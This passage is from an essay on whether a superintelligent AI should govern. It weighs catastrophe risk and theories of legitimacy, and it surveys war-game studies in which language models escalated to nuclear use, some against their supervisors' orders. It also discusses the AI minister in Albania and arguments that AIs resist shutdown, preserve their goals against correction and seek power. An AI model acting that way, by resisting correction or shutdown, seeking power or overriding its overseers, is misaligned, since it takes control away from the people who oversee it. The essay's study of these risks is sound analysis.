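If the risk of catastrophe under human government stays the same, catastrophe will eventually happen, and almost any AI with a decent chance of permanently ending the danger looks attractive. If the risk keeps falling, human government is fairly safe even over a thousand years. Advocates of AI rule tend to assume that governments will stay about as good as they are now while AI design keeps improving. But the number of nuclear warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the 1980s to about 12,000 today, which suggests that governments can improve too, though scholars now worry that arms control is breaking down.

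An AI ruler that removed every other danger and had less than a 12% chance of going wrong would therefore beat the middle row over a century, if both kinds of failure were equally bad. They probably aren't, because Bostrom would count a war that killed 15% of humanity as devastation, but the survivors could rebuild, whereas humanity might never recover from a superintelligence that went wrong and couldn't be switched off. If only half of the catastrophes under human government were permanent, the AI's chance of going wrong would have to be below about 6%, and if only one in ten were, it would have to be close to 1%.

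People could also wait before building the AI. Suppose an AI built today would have a 10% chance of failing, and ten more years of research would reduce this to 5%. If the risk of catastrophe under human institutions is 0.2% a year, waiting adds about 2%, for a total risk of about 7%, so waiting is better. If the yearly risk is 3%, the total comes to about 30%, and building the AI at once is better. The two choices are equal at a yearly risk of about 0.5%, which is uncomfortably close to guesses based on the nuclear record.

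Yudkowsky's estimate in 2001 was well above that line because he expected nanotechnological war. Most people who give very high estimates today are thinking of AI. But if AI companies are creating most of the danger, governments could reduce it by stopping them, without putting anyone under an AI's authority. Yudkowsky now recommends roughly this, but it depends on governments being sane enough to do it, so his low opinion of them counts against his own plan too.

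### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have no superintelligence to test, but they have put language models in charge of imaginary countries. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes games with eight nations, all controlled by copies of the same model. On each of 14 simulated days, every nation could choose from 27 actions, ranging from disarmament and trade deals to a full nuclear attack. Another model described the consequences. The researchers told the models playing the nations that their actions would have real effects, and did not tell them it was a simulation.

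All five models escalated at first, even when the game began without a conflict, and all built up their armed forces. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 used them in about one action in 500, or roughly once per game that began peacefully. A version of GPT-4 without safety training used them in about 7% of its actions, and one of its explanations was, "We have it! Let's use it." The games were much simpler than real diplomacy, and these models are now old. But *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), a position paper, describes a later study of twelve newer models in which better reasoning didn't solve the problem and some models launched nuclear strikes against their supervisors' orders.

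In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear superpowers. On each turn a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the one it announced. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the 21 games. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved conceding something. All-out nuclear war happened three times, though in two of these cases GPT-5.2 had chosen a less severe action and the game's random accidents escalated it.

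GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models because it held back while they escalated. In games with a deadline, it used nuclear weapons every time and won six out of eight. An examiner who had seen only the open-ended games would have called it the safest of the three models. Anyone who wants to give a model lasting authority would have to worry about which conditions the tests left out.

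Payne's rules reward aggression, so these results sound worse than they are. Territory moves each turn towards whichever side escalated more, and a big enough lead wins the game. A concession nearly always loses ground, and dead civilians don't count in the score. The profiles also describe one leader as anxious to project strength and the other as willing to take high risks. A human who wanted to win this game might well play similarly. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics.

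Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a country with nuclear weapons on whether to use them against a country that had none. Launching always won, and the instructions mentioned no victims. When the country was already winning comfortably, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of the English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. When the English prompt also told it to do all its thinking in English, it launched in 93% of runs, compared with 37% when the prompt told it to think in Japanese. Five other models launched in most runs whatever the language. Language affects people's decisions too. Experiments have found them more willing to sacrifice one person to save five when they read the dilemma in a foreign language. But a human leader doesn't usually switch from favoring an attack to opposing it because somebody edits one line of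 his briefing.

The largest of these tests found more restraint. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used 151 scenarios written by international relations experts, varied the countries in them, and collected about 380,000 answers from eight models. The models earned no points for winning. Every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers to the crisis scenarios, and Claude never did, though the models threatened to use them in 8% to 22%. When a country had to decide whether to acquire nuclear weapons, the models advised against it at least 99% of the time.

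The models were not very consistent, however. Asked the same crisis question five times, a model gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases, and in 24% it switched between nuclear and non-nuclear options. The answers also depended on which country the model was advising. Nuclear threats or strikes made up 31% of the answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that some of this difference between countries may be sensible, because their military doctrines differ.

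A rate below 2% might be acceptable in an adviser whom people can overrule, but it would be dreadful in a permanent ruler. At Gemini's 1.9%, the highest rate in the test, 36 separate crises would give about an even chance of nuclear use. The real chance could be much lower if a model's answers depend mostly on the scenario and few real crises resemble the worst scenarios tested, or higher if an opponent learned how to provoke the model.

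A direct test of step 3 would give people and AIs the same decisions, which neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues did. They cite an earlier war game between the United States and China, without nuclear options, in which the models' responses could be more aggressive than those of national-security experts. The experts in that game knew that nobody would die, and the models were several generations older than today's.

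## Whether superior judgement gives an AI the right to rule

A superintelligence that would govern better than any president or parliament might still have no right to govern. Your neighbour may know better than you when to sell your car, and he may be honest and fond of you, but he can't sell it without your permission. Anyone who thinks an AI should rule because it would rule well has to explain why better judgement is enough to justify governing a country when it isn't enough to justify selling someone else's car.

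Philosophers call the right to rule *legitimacy*. A government can rule well or be popular without it. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) traces the contrary idea, that whoever understands more should govern, from Plato through Jeremy Bentham to the central planners Hayek criticised.

### Guardians, experts and bosses

In the *Republic*, Plato compares a city to a ship whose sailors fight over the helm although none of them has studied navigation. They dismiss the one real navigator as a stargazer. Plato wanted philosophers to rule, after an education that lasted until they were fifty. But he didn't think wisdom alone made power safe, so he denied them private property and families to keep temptation away. The ship comparison also leaves out the part of politics that involves choosing goals, since passengers decide where they want a navigator to take them.

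The American political scientist Robert Dahl called this kind of rule *guardianship*. In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), he argued that guardians would have to know what is good for people, know how to achieve it, and want to do so. He thought no group had shown it could meet these demands. Rost (2026) points out in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that a superintelligence might know everything Dahl thought no human could. Dahl's argument may therefore not work against it.

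Dahl made another argument, which applies even if the guardians are well informed. A patient who follows a doctor's advice can still get a second opinion or stop taking the pills. People can delegate many decisions to experts on these terms, but under guardianship they also give up the final say. Under a Sysop, they would lose the final say without having agreed to it.

The American philosopher David Estlund argues in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that superior judgement does not by itself give anyone the right to rule: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He thinks nobody may coerce others without a justification that every reasonable point of view could accept, and that reasonable people disagree about who the moral experts are. A devout Catholic could accept proof that a superintelligence was the best chemist in the world and still reasonably deny that it knew best how people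 should live.

*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) adds that people normally authorise their rulers conditionally and can withdraw support if the rulers fail. It is hard to see how they could do this with a superintelligence, because its defenders could answer any complaint of failure by saying that the person complaining wasn't clever enough to judge.

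Estlund thinks some people have authority without anyone's consent. After a plane crash, a flight attendant orders a passenger to help the injured. The passenger has to obey even if he would rather not, because refusing would be wrong. An AI might get authority over us in the same way if it alone could stop an engineered plague. But the attendant's authority ends when the ambulances arrive, so the example supports a pivotal act, or perhaps a short-lived AI Nanny, much better than a Sysop.

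Jason Brennan turned Estlund's question around in *Against Democracy* (2016) and asked what makes the voters boss. If a jury ignored the evidence and convicted a man because it disliked his face, nobody would think he had to accept the verdict. Brennan argues that citizens have a similar right not to live under the decisions of ignorant voters. This is a good reply to Estlund because it assumes only that incompetent people have no right to impose their choices on others, not that experts have any special right to rule.

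The argument takes power away from voters without showing who should have it instead. Brennan would decide that by results, because he values a form of government as one values a hammer, for how well it works. His view is therefore more open to an AI ruler than Dahl's or Estlund's, provided that people have good evidence of its competence. He discusses a council of knowledgeable people that could veto laws but not make them. A small country could test an AI by giving it such a veto and taking it back if the results were bad, but nobody could test a Sysop this way.

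### Obeying someone who knows better

In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asks what could justify "subjecting one's will to that of another". He answers that an authority should serve the people it commands, and that it is legitimate if obeying it helps them do better at what they already had reason to do.

Suppose you choose the right dose of a medicine 70% of the time by yourself, and 95% of the time if you do what an AI tells you. You already had every reason to take the right dose, so Raz would say that the AI has authority over you on this subject. He also thinks its instructions should replace your own judgement. If you overruled the AI whenever you disagreed with it, you would be back at 70%. The AI would not have authority over a pharmacist who gets the dose right 98% of the time by herself, because she would do worse by obeying it.

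Raz's theory is the easiest of these for an AI ruler to satisfy. It exempts people from an authority's directives on subjects they understand better than the authority does, as a pharmacist might understand drug safety. A superintelligence would be better than everyone at nearly everything, so this exemption would protect few people. Two other conditions in Raz's theory would protect people more.

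One objection to giving an AI the right to rule because of its superior judgement is that on some matters, deciding for yourself is more important than deciding correctly. Most people think this about whom to marry. If it is also true of how a country governs itself, even an infallible AI would have no authority there. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* argues that Raz's main test, whether people do better by obeying, doesn't explain what makes a democracy legitimate.

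The other condition is that people must be able to know that the authority is legitimate. Placani examines and criticises this condition in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*. People can know this for medicines, because doctors treat many patients and soon see the results. But for rare catastrophes, people with only the AI's record to go on would need about 1,500 years without one to be 95% confident that the yearly risk was below 0.2%. Rost adds that a superintelligence could influence the statistics people used to judge it.

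### Reasons that citizens can follow

John Rawls thought that political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens could endorse, for reasons they can all follow. According to Rost, an AI could fail this test in two ways. Its reasoning may be *opaque*, meaning that engineers could read it if they had better tools, or *incomprehensible*, meaning that nobody could follow it even with a complete record. Rost expects the second problem, because an AI that reasoned only in ways humans can follow would lose its advantage over them.

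That may be too pessimistic, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Few people could quickly find the two prime numbers whose product is 1,022,117, but a child can check the answer by multiplying 1,009 by 1,013. A superintelligence might similarly think of a peace treaty that no diplomat would have found, and then defend it in words everyone understands. But the case for a treaty usually depends on predictions about what other countries will do, which citizens can't check with a simple calculation.

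Rawls's demand also applies mainly to the basic rules, not to every decision. A rule such as "Nobody may kill you without your consent" is easy to understand and endorse. The demand therefore leaves some room for an AI that enforces a few public rules and gives honest reasons for them. The AI would find the demand harder to meet if it used an argument that no citizen could follow to decide whether a copied mind is a person.

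### The kind master

Philip Pettit, an Irish philosopher, defines freedom as *non-domination*. You are unfree if someone has an uncontrolled power to interfere with you, even if they never use it. The usual example is a slave who can do as he likes, but only because his kind master allows it.

In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Sparrow (2023) argues that even a Friendly AI would dominate people, however much it cared about them. He starts from Marvin Minsky's 1970 remark that, if we're lucky, computers might decide to keep us as pets, and says that the pets of kind owners are still pets. In his view, a government's power is compatible with freedom only if citizens can challenge its decisions and, in the end, overthrow it, and nobody could overthrow a superintelligence.

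Sparrow argues that people would not be free under an AI that could turn against them, even if it were certain never to do so. They would be free only if its design made it unable to want to harm them. He doubts that anyone could build a superintelligence with such limits, and he fears that making its motives unchangeable would also make permanent any mistake it had about people's interests.

Luck (2024) replies in *Freedom, AI and God* that the same argument would make the existence of God bad news, because God could interfere with anyone and nobody could vote him out. Luck also imagines future humans so decadent and fearful that they decide to destroy every alien civilisation that might build a superintelligence. He argues that an AI that could never act against human interests would let them do it, while a better AI would stop them. He concludes that we should want to be "optimally free",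 meaning as free as possible while leaving room for someone to interfere when that is right, as parents already can with their children.

Luck gives a good reason to think that freedom from domination isn't the only thing that matters, whereas Sparrow writes as though it nearly were. But readers of Luck's story know that the AI is right, while the people living under it would know only that it had stopped them. Parents are also a reassuring example partly because children grow up and other adults can step in if the parents are cruel. Luck himself isn't confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of master.

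### Lazar's three standards

In *Automatic Authorities* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar asks when anyone may use automated systems to exercise power over other people, and whether such a system could ever rule by itself. He thinks a system has power of its own, and is more than somebody's tool, if it can substantially affect people, could act otherwise, and isn't under anyone else's effective control. A Sysop would clearly meet all three conditions.

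Lazar argues that all power over others needs a defence, because it threatens their freedom, their equality and their ability to govern themselves together. Good results may outweigh these objections but don't answer them. To answer them, power must have justified aims (Lazar's "what" standard), follow proper procedures ("how") and belong to those with the authority to use it ("who").

Lazar's example of the "who" standard is contact tracing in the Covid pandemic. Apple and Google built a system that let phones warn people who had been near an infected person, and to protect privacy they designed it so that health authorities couldn't combine it with their own tracing. The companies may have struck the right balance, but he objects that they made a choice for everybody that belonged to the health authorities of democratic countries.

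Work on alignment deals only with what an AI aims to do. An AI with excellent aims would still have to treat like cases alike, explain itself, hear challenges and face dismissal for persistent misconduct. Its authority would also have to come from the people it governed. Lazar thinks it "extremely unlikely" that an automated system could ever have such authority. He wants researchers to make sure nobody deploys an all-powerful AI, instead of trying to align one.

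Lazar presents this argument as a first pass, and part of it depends on what AI is like now. He says that handing over power would endanger our liberty because nobody can predict exactly what current models will do, and he compares them to a benevolent but capricious dictator. A Singularitarian could answer that a Friendly AI wouldn't be capricious, which would address the danger to liberty but not the loss of self-government.

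Countries hand monetary policy to central banks and still govern themselves, because their legislatures can change the bank's mandate or take the power back. An AI ruler chosen by vote might meet Lazar's "who" standard if it held office on the same terms. A single vote for a permanent ruler would be much harder to defend, because it would also bind everyone born afterwards.

### Rost's six tests

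Rost examines a limited arrangement of this kind in an April 2026 paper. He imagines a superintelligence that at least tries to do its job. A constitution confines it to one area, such as checking whether countries keep their treaties, and leaves everything else to existing governments. People can suspend or dissolve it, and its mandate lapses unless they renew it. This superintelligence would have far less authority than a Sysop or Goertzel's Nanny.

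He applies six tests, trying each one first on a human institution. Two of the tests are *corrigibility* (readiness to accept correction or shutdown) and *subsidiarity* (leaving each decision to the lowest level of government that can handle it).

| Test | Human example | The problem with a superintelligence | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | An American court allowed judges to consult a secret sentencing program, with warnings | Citizens can't follow its reasons | None without new political theory |
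| Accountability | Central bankers answer to legislators | Overseers can't evaluate its answers | Better tools for understanding AIs |
| Corrigibility | Roman dictators had to resign within six months | It could resist anyone who tried to stop it | Technical progress, if it comes |
| Non-domination | Courts, governments and a parliament check the European Commission | Nobody can effectively contest its power | None without new political theory |
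| Subsidiarity | National parliaments can object to European laws | It does everything better, so its job keeps growing | Clear limits with independent review |
| Resilience | Financial regulators added safeguards after 2008 | If it fails, everything that depends on it fails | Several AIs that check one another |

Rost calls the failures on legitimacy, non-domination, subsidiarity and resilience structural, because they would occur however engineers built the AI. He thinks better institutions might fix the failures on subsidiarity and resilience. The problems with accountability and corrigibility depend more on current technology.

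In 458 BC the Romans made Cincinnatus dictator to deal with a military crisis, and he won and resigned within sixteen days. His virtue helped, but he was also one man among many, and the others could have punished him if he had stayed in office, a constraint that an AI would lack.

Rost's most useful point is that the checks on a superintelligence would tend to fail together. If a central bank explains its decisions badly, legislators can still question its governor and appoint somebody else. If three independent checks each missed 10% of abuses, one abuse in a thousand would get past all of them. But if all three relied on the same overseers understanding the AI, any abuse those overseers couldn't understand would get past every check, and as many as one abuse in ten could go undetected.

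An obvious objection is that Rost's tests come from democratic theory, and that the AI was bound to fail them because by definition nobody can understand it. Rost replies that the tests give mixed results for human institutions. This shows that the tests can be passed, but not that they are fair to a superintelligence. His better reply is to admit that he is committed to public reasons and democratic control, and to ask readers who reject these what would replace them. Brennan, for example, could answer that a government should be judged by its results.

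Rost also counts failure on a single test as enough to reject a proposal, and concedes that existing institutions don't fully pass all six.

### The Singularitarian reply

A Singularitarian could start from that concession. Hardly anyone has ever consented to their own government. Philosophers sometimes say that people consent by staying in a country, but David Hume compared this to telling a man who was carried aboard a ship asleep that he consents to the captain's rule because he is free to jump into the sea. *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism* (Gur 2024) recounts Robert Wolff's argument that authority is incompatible with moral autonomy. If Wolff was right, no state has legitimate authority, and an AI ruler without it would be in the same position as existing states.

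But France would still be easier to live with if it went wrong, because the French could vote their government out or leave.

The reply is stronger for an AI that only blocks coercion. If you see a man attacking someone in the street, you may pull him away without anyone's authority, and perhaps an AI may do the same everywhere. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, think that illegitimate coercion is a more promising objection to letting experts choose an AI's values than illegitimate authority is, provided that the AI can coerce people. A Sysop could, but its defenders would say that it coerces only people who are about to coerce someone else.

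The AI might even leave people less dominated than they are now. Violent husbands and local warlords also dominate people, and a Sysop would take away everyone's power to coerce except its own. Pettit accepts that domination comes in degrees. Luck quotes Pettit wondering whether only "god-like creatures, machine-like creatures, or whatever" could sustain the free republic he describes.

This is a good argument for stopping murders, as a bystander does by pulling an attacker away, but a Sysop would also divide up the Solar System and decide which minds count as persons. *Freedom Is All We Need*, a LessWrong post, shows how easily the role can expand. It proposes a superintelligence whose only goal is freedom, and which would stop anyone from creating another with a different goal, although building a computer program doesn't by itself coerce anybody.

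Another objection is that an AI that *only* blocks coercion may still be able to do more. A wall can only block, so nobody is at its mercy. Yudkowsky wanted the Sysop to resemble a law of physics, with the same limitation, but he also left the AI free to drop the role. Because it could use its power in other ways, Pettit would say that it dominates us.

### Would people accept it?

A ruler can have the right to rule without being accepted, and vice versa. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a state a *de facto* authority if it keeps order and people generally obey it because many of them believe it has the right to command. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) writes about this kind of belief, which sociologists also call legitimacy, and argues that even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a crisis of public acceptance. Social media companies gave billions of people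 new ways to speak and still faced anger over who had put them in charge of speech. He thinks people are more likely to accept AI rules that come from institutions they already recognise, with reasons in familiar terms and a real chance to appeal.

In the best-known survey on replacing politicians, IE University in Madrid asked 2,769 people in eleven countries in 2021 about replacing some of their national parliamentarians with an AI that had access to respondents' data. The idea was supported by 51% of Europeans overall, 66% of Spaniards and 75% of Chinese respondents, while 69% of British and 60% of American respondents were against it. With about 250 people per country, each national figure could easily be off by six points.

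The wording of the 2021 question probably matters more than the sampling error. Two years earlier, when the university asked Europeans about letting an AI make important decisions about running their country, only about a quarter were in favour. The 2021 question also included a cut in the number of politicians, which is popular even without an AI. In September 2020, about 70% of Italian voters approved cutting their parliament from 945 members to 600.

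Those respondents had never used ChatGPT, but the results of more recent surveys still vary with the question. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 American adults, and most said that AI should play no role in decisions about how to govern the country. The Collective Intelligence Project, which surveys about a thousand people at a time across dozens of countries, reported the same year that people trusted AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. These results are compatible, since someone may trust a chatbot to answer a tax question without wanting it to decide tax policy. Opinions may also be easy to shift. Luck cites experiments in which people who had been thinking about God were more favourable to AI.

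None of these questions was about a ruler that nobody could remove. Even if most people did accept such a ruler, their acceptance would be weak evidence that it had a right to rule, because a superintelligence that controlled what they heard could have caused them to accept it.

### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 the Albanian prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that Diella, a chatbot that had been helping people get documents through the government's website, would join his cabinet as a minister. According to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*, Diella was to manage and award all public contracts and make tenders "100% free" of corruption, but the government gave no details of how humans would supervise it. Digi24's *Țara considerată laboratorul Europei unde inteligența artificială combate (sau ascunde) corupția* reports that Rama also said he wasn't giving Diella responsibility for final decisions.

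The opposition asked whom the police would arrest if Diella, the AI minister, helped somebody commit fraud, and suggested the programmer. Diella replied from a screen in parliament that it had no relatives to favour and that its loyalty was "mathematical". That may be a good answer to a worry about nepotism, but it leaves open who would be held responsible for the fraud.

Anti-corruption prosecutors put the director and deputy director of the state agency that built Diella under house arrest over allegations that included rigging public tenders. Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, called the AI minister a smokescreen. The allegations may be false, but software that can't take bribes doesn't prevent corruption if the people who run it are corrupt.

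The actress Anila Bisha, whose face and voice the government used for Diella, then sued. She says she agreed only to appear as the website's assistant, under a contract that ended in December 2025, according to Newsit's *Αγωγή στον Ράμα κάνει η ηθοποιός πίσω από την ψηφιακή «υπουργό»*. The government called the suit absurd. Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026) reported in March that she wanted €1 million, and that a court in Tirana had refused to suspend Diella immediately but had let the case continue.

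Diella is poor evidence about how people would treat a superintelligent ruler, since it apparently made no important decisions. It does show that a government can give an AI a public office before settling who is accountable for what it does.

### What the laboratories have said

The companies most likely to build a superintelligence say they don't want it to rule, at least for now. Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude says the company expects to let AIs act more independently as people learn to trust them. It treats giving them high-stakes power that nobody could take back as a much bigger step that calls for extreme caution. Anthropic wants to avoid taking that step now if possible. The company also wants Claude to refuse power it shouldn't have and to cooperate with people who hold it accountable or take its power away.

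OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, says that humanity should control how AI is used and how its behaviour is shaped. It tells models not to pursue goals of their own, such as avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources, and not to appoint themselves enforcers of law or morality. A model that followed these rules could not decide on its own judgement to become a Sysop.

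Abiri (2024), in *Public Constitutional AI*, objects to an earlier constitution for Claude because a private company wrote it for everyone, though the company belonged to no political community that could authorise it. He proposes that a country's citizens help draft a constitution through assemblies and public hearings, and that companies be required to use it when training any advanced model for that country. This would give the rules a better claim to authority than a company's good intentions can, but only where the government lets citizens speak freely.

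Yudkowsky's plan in 2001 was for the AI to work out the long-term relationship between humans and AIs. Anthropic's constitution leaves that question open and expresses the hope that institutions wiser than the company will address it.

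## Whether an AI could be trusted with unchecked power

Anthropic would rather not give an AI power that nobody can take back. In 2001 Yudkowsky was much more willing to, partly because of his theory about why people abuse power. The historian Lord Acton wrote in an 1887 letter that "Power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely". In the same paragraph, which Econlib's *The Acton-Creighton Correspondence* quotes in full, he argued that historians should suspect powerful people such as popes and kings more than others, partly because the law doesn't hold them responsible. Yudkowsky agreed that power corrupts kings, but he thought the cause was biological and wouldn't affect a machine.

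### Why power corrupts people

In his 2001 work on Friendly AI, Yudkowsky argued that people have an innate tendency to abuse power because evolution rewarded it. Seven years later, in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, he described how this happens. A rebel sincerely believes that he is better than the corrupt old rulers, but after he takes over, he starts to behave as they did. He never planned this, but he inherited the tendency from ancestors who did the same thing and had children.

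If that is right, a person who feels that he ought to seize power for everyone's benefit has little reason to trust the feeling. Yudkowsky therefore recommended a seemingly absurd rule against cheating to seize power for the good of the tribe, even when it would be good for the tribe. But he meant the rule for humans and wouldn't have imposed it on a society of AIs with accurate judgement. He saw essentially no chance that power would corrupt a Friendly AI.

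This argument has considerable merit, because greed, vanity, jealousy and favouritism towards relatives explain much of the worst government in history, and developers need not build them into a machine. Yudkowsky acknowledged that his view that the AI should become as powerful as it could was "strictly contingent" on power corrupting only humans, and he wanted the AI to be able to decide against becoming so powerful.

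But he was imagining a mind that programmers would design part by part, so it would lack any vice they didn't put in. Companies now train AI systems on huge amounts of human writing and can't list everything the systems learn from it. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security holes. The model then gave malicious answers about 20% of the time to a set of questions unrelated to code, sometimes recommending that AIs enslave humans. The result shows that a nasty trait can appear in an AI without anyone intending it, although power wasn't the cause in this case.

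Rulers can also go wrong without being greedy. A reader commenting on *Seq Rerun Why Does Power Corrupt?*, a discussion of another post Yudkowsky wrote in 2008, pointed out that rulers get strange ideas and believe they are doing good because their yes-men say so. The reader thought this showed the value of an official opposition. An AI that nobody was clever enough to contradict could have the same problem even if it had no selfish desires.

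### Power is useful for almost any goal

Another answer to Yudkowsky is that an AI might resist control and seek resources even if power doesn't corrupt it. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, imagines a robot whose only goal is to play chess. Unless its designers are careful, it will resist anyone who tries to switch it off, because it can't win games while it is off. It will also try to acquire more resources. Omohundro calls such tendencies "drives" and expects them in any sufficiently advanced AI "unless explicitly counteracted". Omohundro's *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) explains that agents seek resources because most goals take physical and computing resources, and an agent can usually do better with more of them.

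Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, divides the argument into two claims. The *orthogonality thesis* is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A superintelligence might, for example, want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay. The *instrumental convergence thesis* is that some intermediate aims, such as staying in existence, are useful for so many final goals that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because an AI could pursue these aims without feeling any urge to, just as most people fill out their tax returns only to stay out of trouble.

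One of these intermediate aims, keeping one's final goals unchanged, is especially important for a ruler. Bostrom calls it *goal-content integrity*. If programmers gave the sand-counter a different goal, it would count less sand in future, so it has a reason to stop them. Bostrom thinks this can matter more than survival for software, because if one copy of a program is lost, another can carry on with the same goal. But he allows that an AI might change its goals so that others could trust it to keep a bargain, or because it already had the goal of becoming more compassionate.

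An AI that needs power only for its work may resist leaving office much as a president who loves power would. Good intentions don't remove the problem, because an AI whose goal is to prevent murders can prevent more of them if it stays in office.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power would help with many goals, but says it doesn't follow that AIs would seize it from humanity. Money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He says that to predict a catastrophe, we would need reasons to think AIs will care so little about such things that they would permanently disempower everyone.

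Thorstad doesn't find those reasons in the usual examples of AIs with the wrong goals, many of which involve very simple systems. One program was rewarded for having few visibly dry tomatoes, and learned to put a bucket over its head instead of watering them. Language models interpret instructions much better. Thorstad told GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It answered no and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that the model could identify what people would want, but weaker evidence about what it would do, since people sometimes steal even when they can explain why theft is wrong.

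The bank robbery comparison also fits an AI that stages a coup better than one that people put in charge. If the builders of a Sysop hand it the contents of the vault, it only has to decide not to give the money back, which takes much less ruthlessness than robbing the bank.

### When the prize is absolute power

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defines an agent's power roughly as the range of outcomes it can bring about. He argues that if we know nothing about an agent's final goals, we often can't predict much about what it will choose, because agents want different kinds of power. An agent that is satisfied with almost any outcome mainly wants to prevent a few disasters, while one that is hard to please wants to make a few rare outcomes more likely.

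Absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, is an exception because no agent that maximises expected utility would prefer anything else to it. Such an agent would find nearly absolute power almost as attractive. The argument from instrumental convergence is therefore strongest when an AI has a good chance of controlling everything, and weakest when there are many other agents and seeking power is risky.

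A simple model shows how large the difference could be. Suppose an agent assigns each possible outcome a random value between 0 and 1, independently of the others. If it can choose freely among $k$ outcomes, the best of them is worth on average

$$\frac{k}{k+1}.$$

An agent with only one possible outcome can expect an average value of 0.5, one that can choose among nine can expect 0.9, and one that can choose among 99 can expect 0.99. Suppose each of the first two agents can try to seize control, and gets to choose among all 99 outcomes if it succeeds but receives a value of 0 if it fails. Based on these averages, the first agent should try if its chance of success is above about 51%, but the second should try only if its chance is at least about 91%. An AI that already has good options therefore has less reason to gamble. The builders of a Sysop would be offering it all 99 outcomes without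 a gamble.

Tarsney doesn't claim that real AIs will have random goals, and says their values might make them uninterested in power. Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* also uses decision theory and is more sceptical. According to Tarsney, Gallow accepts that some goals are convergent but doesn't think power is one of them. It is therefore unclear how strongly a real AI would be drawn to power. But Tarsney points out that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligence would seek power should worry us, and anyone planning to make it their permanent ruler would presumably want a far lower chance.

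### Mistakes that nobody can correct

Even if the builders solve this problem and their AI wants power only for the job they gave it, its goals could still contain a small error. It might protect every person but use a test for who counts as a person that wrongly excludes patients who are conscious but can't move or speak. If there were one such patient for every 100,000 people, 80,000 people in a world of eight billion would have no protection. Doctors have made this mistake with individual patients, and relatives and other doctors have sometimes persuaded them to look again. The AI would hear the same complaints but understand them as requests to protect things that weren't people.

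Goal-content integrity, an AI's tendency to preserve its goals, would make an error in those goals permanent. Yudkowsky argued that a Friendly AI would keep its good goals for the same reason that Gandhi wouldn't want to become evil. The argument applies equally to goals that are slightly wrong, so an AI whose goals were 99.999% right would have the same reason to protect the 0.001% that was wrong.

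Yudkowsky had thought about this in 2001. The AI was to treat its goals as open to correction. It was also to believe that it couldn't predict its programmers' guidance well enough to act without it, and that they might have to change its source code as well as its goals. This is a good approach for an AI that is still learning. But the Transition Guide was supposed to grow far beyond its programmers, and to be the final authority, it would at some point have to stop waiting for their guidance.

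### The off switch

An AI has final authority only if people can't switch it off whenever they want, because whoever controls an off switch can overrule it. Giving an AI that authority therefore means giving up the obvious precaution, and its builders have to get everything important right before they turn it on.

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) describe how an AI might at least welcome the switch. Suppose it is 90% sure that a plan is worth 10, and thinks there is a 10% chance that the plan would be a disaster worth −50. If it simply goes ahead, it can expect $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 50 = 4$. If it lets a person decide first, and the person makes the wrong choice a fraction $e$ of the time, it can expect

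$$9(1-e) - 5e = 9 - 14e.$$

The AI should therefore let the person decide as long as she is wrong less than about 36% of the time. But if the AI is 99.9% sure of its plan, it should let her decide only if she is wrong less than about once in 200 decisions. An AI that knew a great deal, or was badly overconfident, would have little reason to let her decide.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that humans' ability to overrule an AI is a disadvantage to the AI whatever its goal, provided the goal takes time to achieve, since an AI that has to stop early achieves less. The paper calls this an incentive rather than a prediction, because the argument shows which way the AI would lean but not how far.

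In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that an AI with almost any goal would have a reason to avoid being shut down, because "you can't bring the coffee if you're dead". MIRI tried and failed to find a formula for an agent that would let people shut it down but wouldn't try to get itself shut down. Yudkowsky sees two ways to build a safe superintelligence, neither of them currently feasible. One is a sovereign, such as an AI that implements CEV, which wants exactly what people would want and so needs no off switch. He considers human values too complicated to teach correctly on the first try. The other is a *corrigible* AI, which accepts correction even though its goals are not quite right. He thinks this looks slightly less hopeless, but compares it to training a system on a great deal of arithmetic and then getting it to say, as a special exception, that 222 + 222 = 555.

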